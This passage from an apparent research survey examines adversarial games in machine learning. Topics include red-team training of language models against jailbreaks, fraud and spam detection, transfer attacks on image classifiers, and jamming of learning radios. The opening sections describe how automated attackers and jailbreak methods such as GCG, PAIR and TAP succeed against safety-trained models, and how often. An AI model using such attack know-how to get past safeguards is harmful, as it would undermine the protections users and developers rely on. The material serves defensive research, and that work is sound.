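Liu and colleagues make clear that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one. Balcan and colleagues' example shows that convergence can fail even in a much simpler game with exact best responses.

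### Prompts that the attacker never sends

In a zero-sum game, the attacker has an incentive to look for any prompt whose average reward is below the equilibrium level. In other games, it may have no incentive to look for a prompt that would harm the defender. In an invented example, the attacker has two prompts, and prompt 2 lowers its payoff by 2, perhaps because the rewrite breaks a rule about format. The table gives the attacker's payoff first and the defender's second.

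| | Safe reply | Unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Prompt 2 | −2, 1 | −1, −1 |

Suppose the defender answers prompt 1 safely and prompt 2 unsafely. The attacker gets 0 from prompt 1 and −1 from prompt 2, so it sends prompt 1. The defender loses nothing by answering prompt 2 unsafely, because the attacker never sends it. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but a real attacker who does not care about the format could still use prompt 2.

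Wen and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition, subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, in which the defender responds best to each prompt separately, including prompts that the attacker never sends. The safety proof is then even shorter. A refusal always scores at least 0, and the defender gives only the replies with the highest reward for each prompt, so all its replies score at least 0. This holds whatever the attacker wants, even if replies are random.

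The stronger guarantee comes from a stronger assumption: the definition requires perfect replies to every prompt, and the attacker plays no role in the proof. In training, however, the defender learns only from the prompts it receives, and its replies to other prompts depend on how well that learning carries over.

Paulus and colleagues reject zero-sum rewards for another reason. An attacker that won whenever the defender did badly could win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. In AdvGame, the attacker instead gains when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful, and it gains nothing from gibberish. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if each player can set the probability of every possible text separately, because each player is penalised for departing from its original model and therefore has a single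 best response.

With the penalty, the attacker also never completely rules out a prompt that its original model could have written. The defender therefore has a reason to respond well to all of them, which removes the problem in the example above. But the defender cannot completely rule out an unsafe reply either. With a penalty of strength β, its odds of choosing one reply over another equal the original odds multiplied by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. AdvGame uses β = 0.1. If the original model gives a harmful reply half the time and a safe one scores 1 more, the probability of the harmful reply falls to about one in 22,000. If the safe reply scores only 0.2 more, the harmful one still has a probability of 12%. Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues also train with such a penalty, but their theorems do not include it.

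### How well the trained models did

All three projects trained small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They measured safety mainly by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful reply. They measured usefulness by the share of harmless prompts that the model answers and by tests of knowledge and instruction following.

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, one of which had its safety training removed beforehand. For the other four, Self-RedTeam improved safety scores by 33% to 45% on average. On WildJailbreak, a test set that includes disguised harmful prompts, attacks on the five trained models still succeeded 21% to 54% of the time. The Qwen models followed instructions as well as before or slightly better, but Llama did somewhat worse.

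Part of this usefulness came from extra training on ordinary answers. Without it, the largest Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4o in a test of instruction-following fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. With it, the win rate was 38.1%, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 37% instead of 27%. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time against a baseline defender trained on fixed prompts with the same extra training.

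AdvGame's safety gains were larger. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate of disguised prompts fell from 69.6% to 8.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered in the same test set fell from 100% to 94.4%. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed close to the original or improved. Llama's share of harmless prompts answered fell much further, from 98.8% to 69.9%. AdvGame did better than Self-RedTeam on most of these tests, but its training could use up to 768 GPU-hours, compared with about 8 to 16 for Self-RedTeam. It also used a larger judge, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the game's design.

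MAGIC cut the attack success rate on the same test set from 70.1% to 19.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with almost no loss of usefulness. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 58.3% to 7.6%, but the model's win rate on an instruction-following test also fell, from 38.1% to 31.0%. MAGIC and AdvGame don't compare their methods with each other, and their figures come from different judges.

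Both rival projects retested Self-RedTeam, which provides an outside check on its results, although from researchers with a competing method. Liu and colleagues scored most of their fixed tests with the judge WildGuard, Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, and Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o. The table shows the attack success rates, in percent, before and after Self-RedTeam training for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

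| Test set | Original paper | Retest with Qwen3Guard | Retest with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 36.5 → 25.5 | 38.6 → 22.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 44.2 | 69.6 → 41.1 |
| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 36.3 → 23.7 | 31.6 → 16.8 |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 32.7 → 32.3 | 36.3 → 36.3 |

The retests confirm an improvement of roughly 30% to 47% on three of the test sets. In both retests, the improvement disappears on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that Liu and colleagues had cited as evidence that their gains did not depend on the judge. The comparison for Llama is weaker because Wen and colleagues copied Self-RedTeam's scores from the original paper, which used a different judge, and Paulus and colleagues trained their own version from the published code. That version answered 72.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues had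 reported 93.6% for theirs.

### How much the adaptive attacker adds

If playing the game matters, a defender should do better when trained against an attacker that learns than against one that does not. Paulus and colleagues tested this by training the attacker only to follow the required format. The defender's usefulness hardly changed, and the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench, from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN and from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak. Other parts of the design mattered more. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing pairs, and 49.5% when AdvGame generated its training texts with only the latest version of each model instead of the usual running average of recent versions. None of these tests used a zero-sum reward, so they do not address the argument about gibberish.

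Wen and colleagues found that training against a learning attacker had a different benefit. It made the defender more useful but no safer on WildJailbreak, where attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% after training against a frozen attacker. The defender trained against the learning attacker answered more harmless prompts, 94.5% compared with 81.2% on one test, and had a higher win rate for following instructions, 33.2% compared with 23.5%.

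Some evidence suggests that training settles. Liu and colleagues report that their defender's rate of harmless replies stabilised near 100% during training. Wen and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training, and when the results levelled off, they took this as a sign of equilibrium. But a stable score may only mean that this attacker has stopped finding new prompts, whereas at the equilibrium in the theorems, no prompt would improve the attacker's result. After training, MAGIC's defender still complied with 85.4% of harmful requests under X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans over several turns of conversation, compared with 94.9% before training.

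Attacks that adapt to the finished model test more directly whether an attacker could still gain. Paulus and colleagues ran three on AdvGame's Qwen defender. PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to refine readable prompts, succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time. GCG, which searches for strings that need not be readable, succeeded 25.3% of the time, compared with 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's attacker has to stay close to ordinary language, so its defender never trained against such strings. Paulus and colleagues leave them to a separate filter that looks for improbable text.

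## How much does it matter what attacker and defender know about each other?

In the last section's training games, the developers wrote the attackers' aims. A bank rarely knows as much about the people who try to defraud it. Some want to empty an account at once, while others take small sums for months. The attacker lacks information too, because few companies publish their models. Either side can assign probabilities to what it cannot see, as a radio does when it does not know whether its neighbour is malicious.

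### Several kinds of attacker

The detection game of Dritsoula and colleagues has one kind of attacker, whose payoffs the defender knows. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) extends it to several types. An attacker of type *i* gains u_i(v) from behaviour *v* if the defender misses it, and loses d_i(v) if the defender flags it. The attacker's gain is the defender's loss, and false alarms are a further loss to the defender. The defender does not know which type it faces, but knows the probability p_i of each type, the share p_a of attackers among all agents, and how often normal users behave in each way. Unlike the earlier game, the model also covers cases where a flagged attack earns the attacker nothing, as when a bank blocks a fraudulent payment.

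To solve the game, suppose the defender decides that type *i* may gain at most G_i on average. If the defender flags *v* with probability π(v), type *i* gains u_i(v) − π(v)·(u_i(v) + d_i(v)) from it. This stays within the limit only if π(v) is at least (u_i(v) − G_i)/(u_i(v) + d_i(v)). Any more flagging would only add false alarms, so the defender uses the smallest probability that holds every type to its limit:

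π(v) = max over *i* of (u_i(v) − G_i)/(u_i(v) + d_i(v)), or 0 if that is negative.

Lower limits reduce what attackers gain but cause more false alarms, so the defender chooses the limits that minimise its total loss from attacks and false alarms. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that this gives an equilibrium strategy. A defender facing three types of attacker therefore has to find only three limits, however many behaviours there are. To apply the strategy, the defender draws a number *t* between 0 and 1 at random and flags every behaviour for which π(v) is at least *t*.

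The small detection game from two sections ago extends in the same way, with the same normal users and penalty for false alarms. Its original attacker, here called greedy, gains 2 from a weak attack or 4 from a strong one. A second type, the quiet attacker, gains 3 from a weak attack and nothing from a strong one. Both types lose 3 if flagged, and the defender still always flags strong attacks.

| Probability that an attacker is quiet | Defender flags weak-looking behaviour | Greedy attacker's payoff | Quiet attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff per attack |
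|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1 | – | −1.4 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 1 | 2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 0 | −1.7 |
| 1 | 100% | – | 0 | −1.2 |

Flagging weak-looking behaviour a third of the time is still enough against the greedy attacker. More flagging helps only against quiet attackers. It reduces the defender's loss by 3 for each quiet attack but adds 1.2 through false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if more than 40% of attackers are quiet. Below that level the defender does not flag more often, and a quiet attacker gains 2 instead of nothing. Roussillon and Loiseau found a similar pattern in a simulation with two attacker types that had opposite goals. The second type did better when it made up 5% of attackers than when it made up half.

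If the two types of attacker are equally common, the defender gets −1.7, compared with an average of −1.3 if it knew which type it faced. If it wrongly believes that only 20% of attackers are quiet, it gets −1.9. A defender that does not trust any estimate can flag weak-looking behaviour two thirds of the time, which gives it −1.8 whatever the mix.

As in the game with one type of attacker, the defender's strategy is also a security strategy, so it works equally well if the attackers don't know the defender's probabilities or believe different ones. But the defender does need its own probabilities to be right and its list of attacker types to be complete. In the example, a defender that hasn't considered quiet attackers treats them exactly as it would if they were rare.

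### Learning the limits from data

Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million behaviours, and a defender cannot estimate how common each one is among normal users. Roussillon and Loiseau avoid having to estimate this by choosing the limits that would have worked best on a sample of past cases. The defender does not need to know the share of attackers, the probability of each type or the habits of normal users, since the sample reflects all three. The probability of finding an exactly optimal strategy approaches one exponentially fast as the sample grows, although convergence can still be very slow in some games. However, the sample must record which type of attacker was behind each attack, and the defender must know what every type gains and loses from the behaviours in the sample.

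In a test with random payoffs, four types and 19 yes-or-no features, samples of only 100 cases gave nearly optimal results, although there were 524,288 possible behaviours. A second experiment used 284,807 real card payments by European customers, 0.172% of them fraudulent. Roussillon and Loiseau replaced the real fraudsters with a single type of attacker, who gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. Blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of the amount.

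Under the formula, the bank flags a payment of *A* euros with probability 1 − G/A, which limits the fraudster to an average of *G* euros whatever amount it tries. With ℓ = 0.006, the bank flags payments of €700 about 90% of the time, which implies that *G* is about €70. With ℓ = 0.074, it flags them about 10% of the time, and *G* is about €630. The bank's costs are lowest when the share of legitimate payments above *G* is p_a/((1 − p_a)·ℓ), which comes to 29% in the first case and 2.3% in the second. The experiment shows what an optimal rule looks like on realistic amounts, but it has one type of attacker and no real opponent, so it does not test how well the method handles uncertainty about aims.

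A defender without past data can adjust its limits as cases arrive. It lowers the limit for a type each time it meets an attacker of that type, and raises a limit when the current rule would flag a normal user. Roussillon and Loiseau measure regret against the best fixed strategy and, unlike the bandit methods for radios, account for how attackers would have responded to that strategy. In simulations, total regret was below 5,000 after 50,000 cases, or less than 0.1 per case in a game where most payoffs were between 10 and 20. Regret grew with the number of types but not with the number of features. To learn this way, the defender must find out after every decision whether it faced an attacker and, if so, of which type. A bank may hear from customers about fraud it missed, but it may never learn much about the people who committed it.

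*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) had earlier applied the same idea to models that predict a number. The learner knows only probabilities for the attacker's aims, and the paper gives conditions under which the game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium. It also compares the equilibrium strategy with an ordinary Nash strategy, a worst-case strategy and linear regression. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021) later studied the same class of games in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*. The two sides' aims conflict in these games but need not be exact opposites, so the defender's equilibrium strategy is not necessarily a security strategy. When it isn't, the attacker's beliefs about the defender also matter.

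### Forecasting the attacker instead

Standard game theory assumes common knowledge, which means that each player knows the facts of the game, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Harsanyi's types relax this, but the players must still agree on the probabilities with which nature assigns those types. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) consider both assumptions unrealistic in security, where opponents try to hide information from each other. They propose adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender makes its own probability forecast of what the attacker will do and chooses the defence with the best average result under that forecast, instead of looking for an equilibrium.

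If the attacker sees the defence before acting, the defender can forecast the attack by simulation. It draws a set of attacker payoffs and beliefs from the range it considers plausible, works out the best attack for them, and repeats this many times. It then uses the frequency of each attack as its probability. The defender does this for every defence it is considering and picks the best. A transmitter makes the same calculation when it commits to a sending rate without knowing whether the jammer's cost is 0.3 or 0.5, so in this case the method differs little from a Bayesian Stackelberg game.

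The two approaches differ more when both sides choose at once. The attacker's choice then depends on what it expects the defender to do, so the defender has to predict what the attacker expects. This brings back the endless chain of beliefs that Harsanyi removed. Ríos Insua and colleagues let the defender follow the chain for as many levels as it has information about, then assign probabilities at the next level that favour no particular choice.

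The result can depend heavily on the level at which the defender stops. In the original detection game, with only greedy attackers, each further level switches the defender between ignoring weak-looking behaviour and always flagging it. The attacker goes weak 40% of the time at equilibrium, and a defender that relies on a forecast always flags weak-looking behaviour if it expects more weak attacks than that, and never if it expects fewer:

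| Defender's approach | Flags weak-looking behaviour | Defender's payoff if the forecast is right | Defender's payoff if the attacker anticipates the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 30% weak attacks | Never | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Forecasts 50% weak attacks | Always | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Plays the equilibrium | One third of the time | −1.4 | −1.4 |

A correct forecast raises the defender's payoff by 0.1 or 0.2, but an attacker who has worked out the rule lowers it by 0.6 or 0.8. Forecasting is therefore most useful against attackers who have habits or make mistakes, as Dalvi and colleagues suspected real spammers do.

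Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, applied the method to classifiers. Their filter works like that of Dalvi and colleagues, except that it assigns a probability to each change a spammer might have made instead of treating the spammer's changes as known.

To see how the forecast affects decisions, suppose that 2 in 1,000 spam messages naturally contain a certain phrase, as do 20 in 1,000 legitimate ones. Another 100 in 1,000 spam messages would contain it if the spammer added it. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the filter should block messages with the phrase when the probability that the spammer adds it is above 18%. It would therefore let them through if the forecast were 0% and block them if it were 100%. An error in the forecast changes the decision only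 if it moves the forecast across the 18% threshold, so even a large error may make no difference.

Ríos Insua and colleagues report a test on a public collection of email, in which the spammer could add one word that is common in legitimate mail. Under this attack, an ordinary filter's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%. The filter based on adversarial risk analysis was 91.9% accurate under attack and missed 17.7% of spam. The paper lists the ordinary filter's false-alarm rate as 68%, which cannot be right, because a filter with that rate that also missed 19% of spam would be at most 81% accurate, not 88.6%. A rate of 6.8% would fit the other figures, and the new filter's 1.9% is still well below that. The test favours the new filter, though, because the simulated spammer makes the kind of change the filter tries to forecast.

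A forecast can also improve with experience. Ríos Insua and colleagues describe a learner that keeps several models of its opponent and gives more weight to those that predict well. In a repeated game of Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, two ordinary Q-learners did not settle on a good outcome. A learner that forecast its rival's moves from the frequency of its past moves reached its preferred equilibrium, where it gets 1 per round and its rival gets −2.

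The main practical obstacle is computation. The spam filter needs the probability of every possible message under each class, and a simple model can supply these only by ignoring how words occur together. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) moves most of the computation into training, by drawing simulated attacks from the defender's uncertainty about the attacker and training the classifier on them. This resembles adversarial training, except that the attacks vary with what the attacker might want. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) treats the attacker's action as random and derives adversarial training as a limiting case.

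### An attacker who cannot see the model

In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target model builds adversarial examples on a surrogate model, which it trains or borrows to imitate the target, and hopes that they fool the target too. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) examines how much it helps such an attacker to know whether the developer has defended the target, for example by adversarial training.

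They ran nine published attacks on 181 image classifiers, 18 of which served as surrogates. The models classified pictures from either CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has larger pictures in 1,000 classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. The table gives the average percentage of pictures that the target models got wrong. The defended surrogate has middling robustness.

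| Target models | No attack | Attack built on an undefended surrogate | Attack built on a defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |

The attacker does better in every row when its surrogate matches the target. The match matters far more against undefended models, where an attack built on the wrong surrogate loses most of its effect, than against defended ones, which resist both kinds of attack fairly well. Two of the nine attacks did not fit the pattern on ImageNet, but they were among the weakest. Earlier evaluations had used only undefended surrogates, and Fenaux and colleagues conclude that this made defended models look safer than they are. On CIFAR-10, the best attack built on an undefended surrogate raised the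 error rate of defended models by 4.6 percentage points, while the best one built on a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports that adversarially trained models are surprisingly fragile to attacks built on other such models. Unlike Fenaux and colleagues, it finds that these surrogates work better against ordinary targets as well. If so, the attacker should use a defended surrogate whatever the target, and the defender would gain nothing by hiding its choice. The study allowed changes of up to 16 levels, two to four times as much as Fenaux and colleagues did, which may explain the difference. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the choice of surrogate alone can produce high success rates. In one of its comparisons, a standard attack built on a single robust surrogate succeeded 78.5% of the time on average against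 four targets. The measured advantage of matching the surrogate to the target therefore depends partly on which models researchers pick.

### The game over surrogates

Fenaux and colleagues use their measurements as payoffs in a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended surrogate. For VNI-FGSM, the attack that did most damage to defended models, the attacker's payoffs are these error rates, in percent:

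| Attacker's surrogate | CIFAR-10, target undefended | CIFAR-10, target defended | ImageNet, target undefended | ImageNet, target defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55 | 15.68 | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 29.82 | 29.47 | 34.84 | 36.41 |

On CIFAR-10 the defender does better with a defended model whichever surrogate the attacker uses, even though defended models misclassify 12.3% of pictures when nobody attacks them. The attacker responds with a defended surrogate, and neither side randomises. The attacker's payoff is 0.2947, slightly below the 0.2982 it would get if the defender used an undefended model. If the least robust defended surrogate replaces the middling one, the equilibrium changes, and the defender uses an undefended model about 10% of the time.

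On ImageNet, an attacker with a defended surrogate does slightly less well against an undefended target than against a defended one, so both sides randomise. The defender uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.3% of the time, and the attacker's payoff is 0.3607. Undefended models do better against a defended surrogate because they make fewer mistakes without any attack, 24.2% compared with 28.3%. The attack itself harms them more, adding 10.6 percentage points to their error rate and 8.1 to that of defended models. Some of the benefit of mixing therefore comes from ordinary accuracy, which a defender would value even more if, as is likely, most pictures it receives are not attacks.

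### What disclosure costs

To measure how much transparency hurts the defender, Fenaux and colleagues let it move first and announce whether its model is defended, then compare the attacker's payoff with its payoff when both sides choose at once. Against the VNI-FGSM attack, the defender loses nothing by announcing on CIFAR-10 and 0.34 percentage points on ImageNet. Across the nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. The average loss in those 11 cases was 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet.

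The largest loss from disclosure, 1.04 points, is for an attack that transfers less well than several others, and a real attacker would choose the best one available. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose its attack as well as its surrogate, disclosure caused no loss on CIFAR-10 and a loss of 0.18 points on ImageNet, or about 9 of the 5,000 pictures they tested.

These losses are small even though the choice of surrogate matters a lot. An attacker who wrongly believed that a defended CIFAR-10 model was undefended would cause errors on 15.7% of pictures instead of 29.5%. But at equilibrium the attacker already expects a defended model and nearly always prepares for one, so it learns little from an announcement. Hiding a defence helps mainly against attackers who would guess wrong without being told.

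The defender's losses from disclosure also depend on an assumption about what it can announce. Fenaux and colleagues let it commit only to one model or the other, and they point out that disclosure can never help under this rule. A defender on ImageNet could instead announce that it uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time, choosing independently at random for each picture. The attacker would then get 36.07% whatever it did, the same as if the defender had said nothing. Similarly, the transmitter in the two-channel game loses nothing by publishing its hopping probabilities.

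This fits a rule of cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed in 1883, that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In the surrogate game the probabilities can be public, like the cipher, as long as each draw stays secret, like the key. A key makes a good secret because its owner can easily replace it after a leak, and a fresh draw for every picture replaces the secret automatically. But a company that has deployed a single model cannot easily change whether that model is defended.

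Attackers can also find out whether a target is defended by attacking it. Suppose an attacker thinks a CIFAR-10 target is equally likely to be defended or not, and submits a picture altered with VNI-FGSM on an undefended surrogate. The picture fools an undefended target 85.55% of the time and a defended one 15.68% of the time. If it works, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the target is undefended to 85%. If two separate attempts both work, or both fail, the attacker is about 97% sure whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues assume that the attacker gets only one attempt and that query limits prevent it from probing the model. Where those limits are weak, keeping the defence secret delays the attacker by only a few pictures.

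Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding the defence benefits the defender, and in their game it does. But the payoff counts only misclassified pictures, leaving out the value of disclosure to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, or to outside researchers who might find a flaw before an attacker does. The game also covers the disclosure of only one fact. Publishing the model's parameters would let an attacker build its examples on the target itself instead of a surrogate, and the small effects of disclosure measured here don't show how much that would help.

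## What happens when a jammer attacks a radio that uses machine learning?

A jammer can learn when a radio's transmissions succeed by listening for the short acknowledgements that the receiver usually sends back when a packet arrives. It has to listen because it cannot query the radio the way an attacker can often query an image classifier, by sending it pictures and recording the answers. If the radio uses machine learning to decide when to transmit, a jammer can study or corrupt its model as well as block its packets.

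### Learning when a packet will get through

Radios use machine learning models to share spectrum. For example, US regulators have opened a band at 3.5 GHz, originally reserved for users such as radar, to 5G networks, which must avoid interfering with the radar.

*Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi, 2018) simulates a transmitter that shares a channel with a background user. The background user's packets arrive at random, and once it starts sending, it continues until its queue is empty, so busy slots come in runs. The transmitter measures the power on the channel at the start of each slot. A neural network uses the last ten measurements to classify the slot as idle or busy, and the transmitter sends only if the network classifies it as idle. In a test of 500 slots, the network classified every slot correctly. The transmitter sent 400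 packets and 383 reached the receiver, a throughput of 0.766 packets per slot.

The jammer trains a surrogate model that differs from the transmitter's model in its inputs and its output. The jammer is in a different place, so it measures different power levels, and it needs to predict whether a packet would arrive rather than whether the channel is idle. It uses its own last ten power measurements as inputs and the presence or absence of an acknowledgement as the label. It only has to detect the acknowledgement, not decode it.

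After training, the jammer attacked every slot in which it predicted an acknowledgement. It missed 16 of the 383 packets that would have arrived and unnecessarily jammed 17 of the other 117 slots. Throughput fell to 0.050. Jammers that did not learn were less effective. One that attacked whenever it detected power above the best fixed threshold cut throughput to 0.140, and one that attacked half of all slots at random cut it to 0.383.

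The jammer needs time to collect examples, which gives the transmitter some warning. Erpek and colleagues shortened this time by training a second network to generate realistic examples from only ten measured slots. At one measurement per second, the jammer could start training its classifier after 33 seconds instead of 500. It then missed 10.7% of the packets, about the same as with 500 real examples, but its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 7.6%.

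The jammer can also attack the transmitter's measurements instead of its packets. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) simulates a jammer that transmits only during the short sensing period at the start of a slot. The transmitter's network then classifies an idle channel as busy, so the transmitter stays silent. The attack cut throughput from 98.96% to 3.13% of what a transmitter that never misses an idle slot would achieve. With the same energy, a jammer that attacked the much longer data period could reduce it only to 41.67%.

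In another version, called a poisoning attack, the jammer interferes only while the transmitter is collecting new examples to retrain its network. The retrained network reached 87.27% with no further interference. This loss is smaller, but a monitor watching the data period would not trace it to a jammer.

### Errors made on purpose

The transmitter can poison the jammer's data in return. In the defence that Erpek and colleagues propose, it reverses a small share of its decisions, staying silent in some slots it believes are idle and sending in some it believes are busy. The jammer then trains on a misleading record of when packets arrive. The transmitter reverses the decisions to which its neural network gives the highest confidence scores, because the jammer would otherwise find those easiest to predict.

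| Share of decisions reversed | Packets the jammer misses | False alarms | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.2% | 14.5% | 0.050 |
| 10% | 17.5% | 23.7% | 0.132 |
| 20% | 32.8% | 33.3% | 0.216 |
| 30% | 33.9% | 38.3% | 0.194 |
| 50% | 39.0% | 38.3% | 0.170 |

Throughput peaks when the transmitter reverses 20% of its decisions. Beyond that, the jammer makes few additional errors, while the transmitter wastes more slots. Even at the peak, throughput is only 28% of what it was without a jammer. Deliberate errors are more effective against the attack on the sensing period, where they raise throughput from 3.13% to 76.04%.

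The defence lowers throughput when nobody is attacking. Against the random jammer, throughput fell in proportion to the share of decisions reversed, from 0.383 with none reversed to 0.306 with 20% reversed. If the same proportion holds with no jammer, reversing 20% of decisions would lower throughput from 0.766 to about 0.61.

Deliberate errors also fail against jammers that do not learn. The jammer with a power threshold responds to what is currently on the air, so it jams the transmitter's deliberate errors along with everything else. With 20% deliberate errors, throughput against this jammer fell from 0.140 to 0.120. Erpek and colleagues therefore let the transmitter try different shares of errors and keep whichever gives the highest throughput. In the simulation, the transmitter took about ten rounds of 500 slots to settle on 20% against the learning jammer and zero against the others.

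This search assumes that the jammer keeps to one method. But when the transmitter reverses 20% of its decisions, the simple threshold holds throughput to 0.120, compared with 0.216 for the more sophisticated method. If the jammer can choose either method and has no energy costs, the two sides play a zero-sum game. The transmitter's best plan is then to use the 20% defence in about half of all rounds, which guarantees an average throughput of 0.13, while the jammer uses the threshold nine times out of ten. Because the jammer can switch to the simpler attack, the transmitter gains much less from misleading the sophisticated one.

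The transmitter also has to make these errors while the jammer is still collecting training data, before there is any attack to notice. If the jammer has already finished training, the reversed decisions would not mislead it and would only waste slots.

### The attack and defence game

The radio's decision to defend itself with deliberate errors depends on how likely an attack is, and the jammer's decision to attack depends on how often the radio defends itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Game for NextG Signal Classification* (Sagduyu, 2022) models this as a game. A background transmitter is active half the time. A second radio uses a neural network to detect the transmitter's signal from 16 samples of the received wave, and sends when it detects nothing. An unjammed packet on an idle channel arrives 95% of the time. The jammer trains a network of the same design to predict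 which packets will arrive.

Without a defence, the attack cut the radio's throughput from 0.4594 to 0.0532 packets per slot, and the share of transmitted packets that arrived fell from 0.8996 to 0.1091. When the radio defended itself by reversing some of its decisions, the jammer's accuracy fell at first as the radio reversed more of them. It later rose again, because a radio that makes many errors has few successful packets left for the jammer to predict.

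In the first version of the game, the radio either applies a fixed level of defence or none, and the jammer either attacks or does not. The radio's payoff is its throughput or its success rate. The jammer's payoff is the negative of the same number, minus a penalty for sensing, training and transmitting if it attacks.

To see how the equilibrium works, suppose that the defence gives a throughput of 0.20 under attack and 0.30 without one, and that attacking reduces the jammer's payoff by 0.3. These three numbers are invented. The table shows throughput, and its lower row comes from Sagduyu's simulation.

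| | Jammer attacks | Jammer does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Radio defends | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Radio does not defend | 0.0532 | 0.4594 |

If the radio never defends, an attack removes 0.406 packets per slot, which is more than the attack cost of 0.3, so the jammer attacks. The radio then does better to defend. Against the defence, an attack removes only 0.10 packets per slot, so the jammer stops, and the radio drops its defence. Because neither side can settle on one choice, the jammer has to randomize whether it attacks and the radio whether it defends.

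Let p_A be the probability of an attack and p_D the probability of a defence. Defending gains the radio 0.1468 if there is an attack and loses it 0.1594 if there is not, so it is indifferent when

0.1468 × p_A = 0.1594 × (1 − p_A), which gives p_A = 0.52.

The jammer is indifferent when an attack removes as much throughput as it costs:

0.10 × p_D + 0.4062 × (1 − p_D) = 0.3, which gives p_D = 0.35.

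The average throughput is then 0.248. (Sagduyu's printed formula for p_D gives 1.5 with these numbers, which cannot be a probability, so it probably contains a misprint.)

As in random access, each side's probability of attacking or defending depends on the other's payoffs. If the cost of an attack falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the jammer still attacks 52% of the time and throughput stays at 0.248, but the radio defends 67% of the time. If the cost is below 0.1, the jammer always attacks and the radio always defends, and if it is above 0.406, they never do.

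Sagduyu compares the radio's equilibrium payoff with its payoff under four fixed pairs of choices. The percentages below are averages over both performance measures and different levels of defence.

| Compared with | Sagduyu's result | Example above |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attack, radio defends | +39% | +24% |
| Constant attack, no defence | +269% | +366% |
| No attack, radio defends | −12% | −17% |
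| No attack, no defence | −57% | −46% |

If Sagduyu's averages apply to throughput alone, the radio would deliver about 0.20 packets per slot at equilibrium, less than half its throughput without a jammer.

In equilibrium, the radio does better on average than under constant attack only because the jammer is often inactive. In the example, a radio that defends 35% of the time gets 0.104 while it is under attack, compared with 0.20 if it always defends. Against a jammer that ignores the attack cost in its payoff and always attacks, the equilibrium strategy therefore does about half as well as constant defence, which is the radio's security strategy.

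The radio would do better still by committing in advance. If it credibly announces that it will defend slightly more than 35% of the time, the jammer no longer gains by attacking and throughput is about 0.40. But overestimating the jammer's cost is much worse than underestimating it. If the cost is really 0.2, the jammer responds to the same announcement by attacking constantly, and throughput drops to 0.104. A radio that prepares for a cost of 0.2 and meets a jammer whose cost is 0.3 still gets 0.35.

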